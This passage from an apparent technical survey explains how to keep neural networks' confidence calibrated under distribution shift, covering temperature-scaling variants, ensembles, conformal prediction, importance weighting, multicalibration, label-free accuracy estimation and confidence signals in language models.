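A fixed correction has to compromise between clean and shifted images, but a system that can collect a batch of new images, even without labels, can choose a correction to fit them. In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) prepare six labelled sets in advance, one of clean held-out images and five of the same images pixelated at increasing severity, and fit a temperature to each. For a new batch, they compute the network's average confidence, find the set whose average confidence is closest, and use that set's temperature. A hundred new images were enough for the comparison. In a simpler variant, they pool the six sets and fit one temperature.

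On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings, the adaptive version cut ECE from 22.3% without correction to 10.7%. Ordinary temperature scaling cut it to 16.1%, and the pooled version to 15.9%. On corrupted images, the adaptive version also stayed calibrated when the corruption was mild, while the pooled version did worse than ordinary temperature scaling.

The adaptive method depends on confidence falling when accuracy does. On Office-Home, which has images in four styles, including clip art and product photographs, its expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 14.3%, slightly worse than the 13.9% for ordinary temperature scaling. In four of the twelve shifts, the two methods had the same ECE, which was 28.1% in one case. The adaptive method must have picked the clean set in those four shifts, because the network was about as confident on the new images as on clean ones. These networks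 had also trained on unlabelled images in the new style, which may have raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, avoid damaging any images. They build a hard set by keeping every held-out image that the network gets wrong and only a tenth as many that it gets right. Fitting one temperature T_o to the original set and another T_h to the hard set, they blend the two:

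1 / T = a / T_o + (1 − a) / T_h

The weight a is the network's average confidence on the new images divided by its average on the original ones. On clean images a is about 1, so the method leaves clean calibration nearly unchanged.

This adjustment also depends on how reliable the network's confidence is. A method that infers the size of a shift from confidence corrects least when confidence has fallen least, which is when the network most needs correcting. In the earlier example of a fixed temperature, blur lowered the unscaled confidence from 0.95 to 0.92, which makes a about 0.97. With T_o = 1.5, the blended temperature can't exceed 1.55, however large T_h is, but the blurred images needed a temperature of 3.9. Real networks may lose more confidence than this.

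### A few unrelated images

In the study by Roschewitz and colleagues, one of the simplest corrections was the most effective for single models. They added photographs of textures, such as stripes, to the clean held-out images, gave each texture a target probability of 1/C for each of the C classes, and fitted the temperature as usual.

Suppose a two-class network classifies 1,000 held-out images with a margin of 3 between its logits and gets 88% right. The best temperature is 1.5. Adding 100 textures with the same margin and a target of 50% lowers the average target to 930 / 1,100 = 0.845 and raises the best temperature to about 1.77. On blurred images with a margin of 2.4 and an accuracy of 65%, confidence drops from 0.83 to 0.80. On clean images it drops from 0.88 to 0.85, which makes the network slightly underconfident.

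Corrections that included textures gave the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks, whatever the training loss. Using about 10% as many textures as held-out images balanced clean and shifted calibration well for most tasks and methods. Roschewitz and colleagues chose this share after comparing results on shifted data, which slightly favours the methods that use it, although they used the same share for all eight tasks.

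Stripes and other textures surprisingly improved calibration on mammograms from a new scanner. The textures belong to no known class, so they are OOD in the strictest sense, while most of the test images still show known classes. Calibration under covariate shift and OOD detection are different aims, but both call for lower confidence than a network has after ordinary training, which is probably why the textures helped. A single temperature can only make the network less certain about everything, not teach it to recognise a texture or a new scanner. The results fit this explanation, since the textures helped whether or not they resembled the images in the task.

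Using OOD images after training also avoids the drop in accuracy under covariate shift that Li and colleagues saw with outlier exposure, because changing the temperature doesn't change which class the model predicts.

### A temperature for each input

A more ambitious approach gives each image its own temperature. Energy-based scaling, which Kim and Kwon proposed in 2024, summarises an image's logits by their energy:

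F(z) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Logits of 8, 2 and 1 have an energy of about −8.0, and logits of 3, 2 and 1 have an energy of about −3.4. The method fits one bell curve, P₁, to the energies of correctly classified held-out images, and another, P₂, to those of misclassified images and textures. The temperature for an image is then

T(z) = T₀ − θ₁ P₁(F(z)) + θ₂ P₂(F(z))

T₀ is the ordinary temperature, and θ₁ and θ₂ are constants fitted on the same images. When both constants are positive, an energy typical of errors raises the temperature and an energy typical of right answers lowers it. With T₀ = 1.5, θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 5, the temperature is 2.46 if P₁ is 0.02 and P₂ is 0.20, and 1.15 if P₁ is 0.20 and P₂ is 0.01.

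Density-aware calibration (Tomani et al., 2023) uses distance instead. It compares an image's features at several layers with those of its nearest neighbours and raises the temperature as the distance grows, much as SNGP does inside the network. Because the temperature varies between images, either method can in principle change the error ranking.

Neither energy-based scaling nor density-aware calibration had a clear advantage on natural shifts. Energy-based scaling had outperformed other methods on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, but Roschewitz and colleagues gave the simpler corrections the same extra texture images and found no significant difference between the methods that used them. Plain temperature scaling with these images was at least as good as energy-based scaling, whose published advantage may therefore come more from the extra images than from the energy scores. Density-aware calibration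 helped substantially on mammograms, made some corrections worse on tissue slides and had little effect on three other tasks.

### Starting from a foundation model

Roschewitz and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from foundation models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, both before and after the shift, whichever correction was applied. The foundation models included CLIP and DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because calibration tended to get worse with size among models trained from scratch, and a vision transformer that started from DINOv2's weights was better calibrated than the same architecture trained from scratch.

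Minderer and colleagues had found no benefit from more pretraining data, but only for a convolutional network on clean images, so the two results don't conflict. Pretraining doesn't always prevent overconfidence, though, since almost all the satellite models that Lehmann and colleagues tested became overconfident under cloud. Those models' encoders were frozen, while fine-tuning lets the features adapt to the task, and heavy cloud is a more severe shift than a change of scanner.

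Recalibration still helped after fine-tuning. Temperature scaling with textures gave the best calibration, averaged over clean and shifted data, on six of the eight tasks.

### Calibrate first or average first?

Earlier studies disagree about whether ensembles are better calibrated than their members. To test this, Roschewitz and colleagues drew random groups of three from their trained models and averaged the predictions. The groups had lower calibration error under shift than single models, with every correction the researchers tried. Since a group could mix architectures, its members may have disagreed more than networks that differ only in their random start.

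Fitting a temperature to each ensemble member before averaging always gave a lower ECE under shift than fitting one temperature to the averaged predictions. On clean images, fitting one temperature after averaging was better for five of the eight tasks.

The effect of averaging on confidence can explain both results. Suppose three calibrated members form an ensemble that is 85% accurate on clean images with a confidence of 0.78, and 70% accurate on shifted images with a confidence of 0.68. Recalibrating the ensemble on clean images with temperature scaling raises its confidence there to 0.85. For two classes, the same temperature raises its confidence on shifted images to 0.74, which is higher than its 70% accuracy.

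| Procedure | Clean confidence (accuracy 0.85) | Shifted confidence (accuracy 0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate members, then average | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Average, then calibrate | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Calibrate members with textures, then average | about 0.75 | about 0.66 |

The last row assumes that textures raise the temperature by the same proportion as before, from 1.5 to 1.77. Textures then make the ensemble more underconfident on both kinds of image, because averaging had already lowered its confidence enough. In the actual experiments, textures also often worsened the calibration of ensembles under shift, notably for eye disease, mammograms and tissue slides, and worsened it even more on clean images. An engineer who plans to average models should therefore leave the textures out.

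### The price on clean images

Most of these remedies improve calibration under shift by lowering confidence in general, so a network that was calibrated on clean images becomes underconfident on them. Roschewitz and colleagues saw this trade-off on five of the eight tasks when the correction included textures. The noisy temperature of Tomani and colleagues and the Gaussian process of Lehmann and colleagues had the same drawback.

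Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often shifted inputs occur and how harmful each kind of mistake is. In the texture example, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks by about 0.04 on blurred images and grows by about 0.03 on clean ones, so the average gap improves only if nearly half of the images are blurred. But if acting on a wrong prediction is 20 times as harmful as handing over to a person, some unnecessary handovers in good light may be acceptable in exchange for fewer confident errors at dusk.

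Choosing a correction for each batch reduces the conflict, because clean batches keep the temperature fitted to clean data. This works only if each batch comes from a single condition. A hospital can collect a hundred scans from a new machine before relying on the model, but a self-driving car entering a tunnel has to act on the first few frames.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Extra work before use | Extra work per prediction |
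|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of M networks | M times the training | M times the compute |
| Bayesian average by HMC | hours on eight processors, even for small networks | one pass for each of 90 sampled networks |
| Label smoothing, entropy regularisation, focal loss | almost none | none |
| Temperature fitted on noisy images | repeated passes over the held-out images to find ten noise levels | almost none |
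| Temperature chosen per batch | six passes over the held-out images | average confidence over about 100 new images |
| Temperature fitted with textures | about 10% more held-out images | almost none |
| Density-aware calibration | storing features of reference images | a nearest-neighbour search at several layers |
| Fine-tuning a foundation model | fine-tuning only, if the weights are available | depends on the size of the model |

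Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) takes too much computation for most uses. Izmailov and colleagues needed about two hours on eight data-centre GPUs to sample a network with only two convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, and their experiments used roughly 1,600 GPU-hours in all.

Most engineers have to choose between running an ensemble and fitting a better temperature to a single model. Roschewitz and colleagues got their best results overall by fine-tuning several foundation models, fitting an ordinary temperature to each and averaging the predictions. With three models, each prediction takes three passes, which may be acceptable for reading mammograms but too slow for driving a car. A single fine-tuned model with a temperature fitted on held-out images and textures takes one pass.

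In *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) try to build uncertainty into a pretrained transformer without repeating the whole network. They treat its layers as steps in a random process and train one small block to imitate all the steps, so that uncertainty in early features carries through to the prediction. For images, the block has 2.7 million parameters, against 6.24 million in the original network. They report better calibration and accuracy than earlier uncertainty-aware transformers, but their image tests used a network with only seven layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It is too early to say whether the approach would work on a large foundation model.

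## Can calibration be guaranteed or repaired without labels from the shifted data?

The corrections that did best in earlier tests, such as fitting a temperature on held-out images and textures, aren't guaranteed to work at the next hospital or on the next evening. Some statistical methods do come with a guarantee, but it depends on an assumption about the shift or on feedback after the predictions, because the new inputs alone don't determine their labels. Calibration here means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies or that prediction intervals contain the true value as often as they are supposed to.

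### Two worlds with the same images

Suppose a network receives 1,000 dark patches at dusk and labels every one "shadow". In one world, 900 of them are shadows. In another, only 600 are, and the other 400 are people in dark coats who produce exactly the same pixels. A method that uses only the images must return the same confidence in both worlds. A confidence of 0.90 is right in the first and 0.30 too high in the second, while a confidence of 0.75 is off by 0.15 in both.

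Collecting more unlabelled images doesn't help, because they would look the same in both worlds too. A method that ignored the images, guessed "shadow" or "person" at random and stated 50% confidence each time would be calibrated in both, but its answers would be useless.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this limit in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Knowing the exact distribution of the old inputs with their labels, and of the new inputs without their labels, is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs. That also requires an assumption that leaves only one possible relation between the new inputs and their labels.

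Covariate shift is one such assumption, if the new inputs stay within the range of the old ones. Another is label shift, in which the classes become more or less common but the inputs within each class look the same as before. The two assumptions can give different answers for the same images. Suppose that 20% of the patients at one hospital are sick, and that a spot appears on the scans of 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. A patient with a spot then has a 67% chance of being sick, and a patient without one has a 95% chance of being healthy. A classifier that states these probabilities is perfectly calibrated there. At a second hospital, spots appear on 45% of scans instead of 24%.

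| Scan and prediction | Confidence | Accuracy under covariate shift | Accuracy under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot, "sick" | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| No spot, "healthy" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| All scans | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Under label shift, half of the second hospital's patients must be sick to produce that many spots. The classifier is then underconfident about sick patients and overconfident about healthy ones. No one can tell from the scans which column is true, but someone who knows that the hospital takes more serious referrals has a reason to prefer label shift. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two bell curves, in which any method that estimates the error correctly under one assumption gets it wrong under the other.

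### Weighting the old examples

Under covariate shift, labelled held-out examples can stand in for the new inputs if engineers give more weight to the kinds of input that have become more common. Let h be any quantity that depends on an input and its label, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Its average over the new inputs is

E_new[h] = Σ_x p_new(x) × E[h | x]

Multiplying and dividing each term by p_old(x) turns this into an average over the old inputs:

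E_new[h] = Σ_x p_old(x) × w(x) × E[h | x] = E_old[w(x) h], where w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

The weight w(x) is the ratio of the two input densities. The derivation relies on covariate shift when it uses the same E[h | x] for old and new inputs.

In the earlier example, the network labels pixels at 0.80 confidence and gets 95% of them right in sunlight and 65% right in shadow. When the sunlit share falls from 50% to 10%, the weights are 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for sunlit pixels and 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for shaded ones. With 100 held-out pixels of each kind, the weighted accuracy is (0.2 × 95 + 1.8 × 65) / 200 = 0.68, which is the accuracy on the new mix. An engineer can compute this without new labels, and can fit a temperature to the weighted examples in the same way. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) describes such weighting as the mainstream approach to calibration under covariate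 shift.

Weighting fails for inputs unlike any in the held-out set. If 30% of the new pixels come from night scenes and no held-out pixel does, no weighting of the held-out pixels can show how accurate the network is at night. If the network is right on 68% of the other pixels, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 48% to 78%. For this reason, *KMM-CP* (2026), a paper on prediction sets, states the usual condition that any inputs with zero probability under the old distribution must also have zero probability under the new one.

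Even the first step of a gradual shift can break that condition. In CARLA-C, for example, held-out midday images have zero density at any lower altitude of the sun. Engineers can instead compute densities from the network's features, since the features of midday and afternoon images may overlap. But the weights are then correct only if the features keep all the information in the image that affects the label, and the network may have discarded some.

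The ratio is also hard to estimate. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) trains a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the weight is p / (1 − p), up to a constant that cancels. This classifier is in effect an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, and the weights become less useful as it gets better at separating the two sets. The weight is 49 at p = 0.98 and 99 at p = 0.99, so an error of one percentage point roughly doubles the weight.

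Large weights also reduce the amount of useful data. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of examples is

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

If 99 of 100 held-out images have a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of 99, the effective number of images is about 4.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's outputs into prediction sets that contain the true answer with a stated frequency. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered it in the 1990s. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a network that estimates the distance to the car ahead:

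1. Train the network on one part of the data.
2. Measure its absolute error on n held-out examples.
3. To cover a share 1 − α of true values, take the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest.
4. Put that margin on either side of every new prediction.

Suppose the errors on nine held-out images are 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 metres, and the intervals should contain 80% of true distances. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, the margin is the eighth-smallest error, 5 metres. If a new image comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so it has an 80% chance of being one of the eight smallest. This holds even if the network is badly overconfident.

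For a classifier, one minus the probability of the true class can replace the error. If the resulting threshold is 0.7, the prediction set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.3. Probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 then give a set with one class, and 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 give a set with two.

The guarantee is an average over inputs, so coverage falls if the inputs that the margin covers less often become more common.

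Tibshirani and colleagues repair this with the density ratio. They replace the ordinary ranking in step 3 with a weighted one, in which held-out example i has the share

w(x_i) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x))

of the total, where x is the new input. The new input's own share goes to an infinite error, in case its error exceeds every held-out one. The margin is the smallest error at which the shares add up to at least 1 − α.

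Suppose the errors of 4, 5 and 8 metres came from dim images and the other six from bright ones. Bright images have fallen from two thirds of the data to one third, so each gets a weight of 0.5 and each dim image gets a weight of 2. For a new dim image, the total weight, including its own, is 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 2 + 2 = 11. Errors of up to 5 metres make up 7/11 of this, or 64%. Including the error of 8 metres raises the share to 82%, so the margin grows from 5 to 8 metres. If four fifths of the new images were dim, the weights would be 0.3 and 2.4. All nine errors would then make up only 79% of the total, and the interval would be infinite because three dim images are too few to support a finite one at the target coverage.

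Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, using five variables such as frequency and angle to predict the sound level. They aimed for 90% coverage and repeated the experiment with 5,000 random splits of the data.

| Test data | Weights | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Not shifted | none | 90.2% |
| Shifted | none | 82.2% |
| Shifted | true density ratio | 90.8% |
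| Shifted | estimated density ratio | 91.0% |

This test was favourable because the shifted data came from resampling the ordinary test data, so no new input could lie outside the old range, and because the logistic regression used to estimate the weights had exactly the right form for the shift. Random forests, which are more flexible, achieved the same average coverage, but their intervals varied more and were sometimes much longer. In about 2% of cases, they gave an input a probability of exactly 1 of being new, which would have made its weight infinite, so the team capped the probability at 0.99. Estimating the ratio for photographs, which have thousands of pixels, would be much harder.

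The book *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers versions that rest on other assumptions. For label shift, the weights are ratios of class frequencies. If the size of the shift has a known limit, engineers can make the intervals wide enough for every shift within it. But they have to choose the limit, and in the example of the dark patches, they could not tell from unlabelled images that it was too small.

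### Preparing for many mixes at once

Importance weighting needs examples of the new inputs, whereas multicalibration prepares a model in advance for a whole family of shifts. It requires a predictor to be calibrated overall and within each of many groups, which may overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proposed multicalibration as a protection against discrimination and proved that it is possible for any collection of large groups, with a predictor only slightly more complex than the description of the groups.

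Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, connected this idea to drawing valid conclusions about populations that were not in the data. Let y be 1 if an event happens and 0 if not, and let f(x) be its predicted probability. Suppose that training has made

|E_old[c(x) × (y − f(x))]| ≤ ε

for every function c in some family. If the density ratio w belongs to the family, then under covariate shift

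|E_new[y − f(x)]| = |E_old[w(x) × (y − f(x))]| ≤ ε

so the average prediction on the new inputs is within ε of the true frequency, although the engineer never saw those inputs. *HappyMap* (2023) notes that this weaker condition, called multi-accuracy, is enough for estimating such averages. It also explains what happens if the true ratio is not in the family: the estimate is still competitive with the best weighting that the family contains. To keep the probabilities themselves calibrated, the condition has to hold separately among inputs with the same predicted probability, which is multicalibration proper.

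If the bound is 0.01 each for sunlit and shaded pixels, weights of 0.2 and 1.8 give an error of at most 0.2 × 0.01 + 1.8 × 0.01 = 0.02 on the new mix. A network that gives both kinds of pixel a confidence of 0.80 would fail the condition, even if it is calibrated overall.

The protection covers only the groups the engineer chose. If those groups are based on brightness, but fog hides distant objects more than near ones, the density ratio may be far from anything in the family. The protection also doesn't cover night scenes if the training data has none. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends the theory by proving that a predictor's multicalibration also carries over to some extent under covariate shift, so the groups remain approximately calibrated. That result also depends on how close the true ratio is to the chosen family.

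### When the true answer arrives after each prediction

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data changes. Their method relies on feedback, since it learns the true value after each prediction and before the next. It then adjusts a single number, the error level α_t, which sets the width of the next interval. At a level of 0.10, the margin is the error that 90% of past errors do not exceed. A lower level gives a wider interval. After each outcome,

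α_{t+1} = α_t + γ × (α − err_t)

where α is the target miss rate, err_t is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 if it contained it, and γ is the step size. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005. With a target of 10%, each hit raises the level by 0.0005 and each miss lowers it by 0.0045.

| Prediction | Level used | Outcome | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | hit | 0.1005 |
| 2 | 0.1005 | hit | 0.1010 |
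| 3 | 0.1010 | miss | 0.0965 |
| 4 | 0.0965 | miss | 0.0920 |
| 5 | 0.0920 | hit | 0.0925 |

Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level settles only where 10% of intervals miss. It also can't drift far. Below 0 the interval is infinite and cannot miss, so the level rises again, and above 1 the interval is empty and always misses, so the level falls. Adding up the updates over T predictions gives

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

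With α₁ = 0.10, the right-hand side is 181 / T. After 1,000 predictions, the bound allows a miss rate of up to 28%, but after 10,000 the miss rate must be between 8.2% and 11.8%. The bound holds for any sequence of data, even one chosen to defeat the method.

The bound applies only to the long-run average miss rate. A system that gave an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time would have a miss rate of exactly 10%, but none of its intervals would be useful. Misses can also cluster just after conditions change. Suppose a 10% miss rate requires a level of 0.30 in clear weather and 0.05 in fog. When fog arrives, the level has to fall by 0.25, which takes at least 56 misses. A larger γ would shorten the delay but make the interval widths fluctuate more.

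Gibbs and Candès also bound the gap between the actual and target miss rates at a typical time step, assuming that conditions follow a Markov process and the model stays fixed. Suppose the level that would give exactly the target miss rate moves by 0.0001 per step on average. With ideal error estimates and the best γ, the bound on the root-mean-square gap is then about 16 percentage points, so the guarantee is loose even when drift is very slow. The follow-up paper *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) proves a similar bound without assuming a Markov process. It also allows the model to be refitted and does not require knowing the size of the shift in advance.

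The method did well in two experiments. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks and presented results for four on which fixed intervals clearly failed. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed intervals failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ones stayed near 90% coverage, measured over windows of 500 trading days. They also predicted 2020 presidential election vote totals in about 3,000 US counties, ordered from east to west. Coverage dropped sharply for the fixed intervals where the time zone changed, but stayed close to 90% for the adaptive ones.

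Share prices and vote counts arrive reliably, but a self-driving car may never receive a label for a pedestrian it failed to detect, and a hospital may wait weeks for a biopsy result. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed labels as an open problem.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Without labels, engineers can still try to estimate how far accuracy has fallen. The average confidence would be a correct estimate of accuracy if the network were calibrated on the new inputs, but a shift tends to damage calibration. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates accuracy from the share of inputs whose confidence is above a threshold. Suppose a network is right on 90% of held-out images. ATC sets the threshold at the confidence that 10% of those images fall below, say 0.60. If 30% of the images at dusk fall below 0.60, the estimated accuracy is 70%. This estimate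 can be correct even if all the confidences are too high, as long as the share of images below the threshold still equals the error rate.

Another way to estimate a network's error rate is to measure how often two networks disagree on unlabelled inputs, when both were trained on the same data with different random choices. Jiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that this disagreement rate is close to the networks' error rate. They proved that the two rates are equal on average if the whole ensemble of possible networks is calibrated for every class. For example, if 80% of the networks label certain inputs "cat" and 20% label them "dog", two random networks disagree on such an input with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If 80% of these inputs are cats and 20% are dogs, a random network is wrong with the same probability, 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

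Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Suppose that after a shift, only 60% of those inputs are cats. The error rate rises to 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44, but the networks still disagree on 32%. To know whether disagreement is a fair estimate of the error, engineers would have to check the ensemble's calibration on the new inputs, which requires the same labels they could use to measure the error directly.

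Kirsch and Gal took 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on its own test images and on CINIC-10, which adds downsized ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Calibration error grew as they included inputs on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse on CINIC-10. But the gap between disagreement and actual error levelled off, and actual error rose almost linearly with disagreement. Disagreement may therefore be a useful warning in practice, even though the theory doesn't explain why.

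Garg and colleagues compared these accuracy estimates on many shifts. The table gives each estimate's average error in percentage points, after temperature scaling on the old data. The importance weights here depend only on the network's confidence.

| Shift | Average confidence | Importance weighting | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 11.91 | 10.20 | 6.55 | 4.25 |
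| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.51 | 10.12 | 6.32 | 2.53 |
| Satellite images (WILDS) | 12.84 | 4.31 | 5.74 | 2.70 |
| Amazon reviews (WILDS) | 2.38 | 2.29 | 17.87 | 1.62 |
| Living17, familiar subgroups | 10.46 | 11.05 | 9.87 | 3.95 |
| Living17, new subgroups | 26.11 | 26.96 | 23.53 | 14.49 |

ATC was the most accurate in every row, but it was off by more than 14 points when the animals belonged to subgroups missing from the training data. On the Amazon reviews, disagreement was off by almost 18 points, while the other three methods were off by less than 3. The two networks there started from the same pretrained language model, which may have led them to make the same mistakes. Even a perfect estimate of accuracy would repair only the average confidence, because it doesn't show which predictions are wrong.

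### Matching accuracy at each confidence

Calibration doesn't require the old and new inputs to have the same distribution. If images of sunny fields replace images of sunny streets, but the network is equally accurate on both at each confidence level, its calibration doesn't change. Dong and colleagues show that, under covariate shift, a network stays as well calibrated as before if and only if, at each confidence level, the average true probability of being right is the same for the old and new inputs.

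Their expectation consistency loss (ECL), from May 2026, penalizes differences during training between the average true probabilities for old and new images at the same confidence. It needs labelled old images and unlabelled new ones. The true probabilities are unknown, so a second output layer estimates them. The loss sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average estimates for old and new images in each bin. It weights each gap by the bin's share of the new images. If the averages at 0.80 confidence are 0.80 for old images and 0.68 for new ones, that bin has a gap of 0.12. Training changes which images receive which confidence to reduce these gaps.

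In one test, Dong and colleagues trained networks on two sets of handwritten digits and measured ECE on photographs of house numbers. The table gives ECE in percent. The last column shows ECE after calibration with labels from the house numbers.

| Network | No correction | Temperature scaling | Importance weighting | ECL | With new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 21.5 | 1.03 |
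| ResNet20 | 68.2 | 68.1 | 59.4 | 36.8 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet40 | 80.8 | 77.2 | 72.9 | 38.4 | 0.86 |

ECL removed about half to two thirds of the error, and a method based on distributionally robust learning came close, with ECEs of 23.7%, 40.1% and 42.0%. Both left the networks badly calibrated. The shift was extreme, since an ECE of 80.8% implies an accuracy below 20% if the network was overconfident throughout. When the new images were also handwritten digits, ECL reduced the error to between 5% and 9%.

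The theorem uses the true probabilities and assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. In practice, the second output layer learns its estimates from old images, so the repair also depends on those estimates being right on new images. If the network's features don't capture a pedestrian in the dark, the second layer receives the same uninformative features as the first and may estimate no gap where there is a large one.

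Even a modest number of labels from the shifted data is probably worth collecting. If a network is right on 70% of images at dusk, a random sample of 100 labelled dusk images estimates its accuracy to within about 9 percentage points, 19 times out of 20, and 400 images halve that margin. The estimate requires no assumption about how the shift arose. But labels from dusk don't show how accurate the network will be in fog, so each new condition needs its own sample.

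## Do the same findings hold for language models?

A language model writes its answer as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability. As with an image classifier, engineers want its confidence to fall when its accuracy does. This is harder to test for a language model, because a written answer has no single obvious probability and because nobody can say exactly where the training data ends. Dusk is clearly outside the training data of a driving network trained on midday images, whereas a language model's training data, drawn from much of the public internet, probably includes some Arabic, Java and organic chemistry, in proportions that its users rarely know.

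### Three places to look for confidence

The first source of a confidence estimate is the model's token probabilities. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product is 0.36, but a product shrinks with every extra token, so long answers would always look doubtful. The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean, which is 0.71 here. This still measures how predictable the wording is, rather than how likely the answer is to be correct. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are the same answer, but the model has to divide its probability between them.

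Measuring confidence by agreement between answers avoids that problem. The model answers the same question many times, and its confidence in an answer is the fraction of responses that match it in meaning. If 70 of 100 responses name Canberra, the confidence in Canberra is 0.70. This takes 100 times the compute of a single response, and it fails if the model makes the same mistake every time.

Finally, one can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works even with commercial models that don't expose their token probabilities, but the model generates the number as text, so it need not match the model's internal probabilities.

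Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, compared all three on nine open reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. The models have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows averages over 36 combinations of a model with a set of mathematics or general-knowledge questions.

| Signal | ECE | Brier score | Error AUROC |
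|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, whole response | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Token probabilities, final answer only | 0.296 | 0.297 | 0.622 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Agreement among 100 answers | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

Agreement was far better at numerical calibration and error ranking. The probabilities of the final answer alone did worst, perhaps because a model that has reached "42" in its reasoning will almost certainly write "42" next, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

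### What counts as a shift in text

A language model's training data has no clear boundary, so most studies measure shift from a smaller, better-known dataset, such as the examples used to fine-tune the model or fit a calibration correction. They then test on examples that differ from that dataset in a chosen way.

| What changes | Does it come in degrees? |
|---|---|
| Human or programming language | No natural order |
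| Subject or type of task | No natural order |
| Codebase | No natural order, though one could measure how much two projects share |
| Date | Yes, but a month is not a fixed amount of change |
| Difficulty | Yes, if somebody has rated the questions |

None of the recent text experiments described here varies the shift in a series of steps, as the image corruption experiments do. They compare one dataset or language with another, or at most an easy set with a hard one.

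Defining shift relative to the data used to fit a correction also makes unfitted signals look more robust than they are. In the mathematics tests by Zollo and colleagues, raw token probabilities had an ECE of 0.102 without a shift and 0.101 with one. The shift consisted of fitting the corrections on a different dataset. The raw token probabilities were not fitted to any dataset, so both figures measure the same confidences on much the same questions.

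### Code, graded and ungraded

The benchmark *Uncertainty Awareness of Large Language Models Under Code Distribution Shifts* (2024) tested CodeLlama, a model now several generations old, on realistic shifts in code at varying intensities. The uncertainty methods it compared generally improved CodeLlama's calibration and its uncertainty estimates. How well each method did depended on whether the test measured, for example, calibration error or the detection of wrong answers.

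Newer work on code tests better models but does not grade shifts by severity. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write up to ten programs for each problem. They showed each model its own programs and asked it to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether each was correct. The probability of that single answer token serves as the model's confidence. They compared this measure with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's hidden state, the internal values from which the model produces its answer.

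They trained each probe on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested it on new problems in all three. The study covers only error ranking, and the table gives error AUROC.

| What the score should predict | Signal | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, other language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the program correct? | Confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
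| Is the program correct? | Probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| Is the verdict correct? | Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Is the verdict correct? | Probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |

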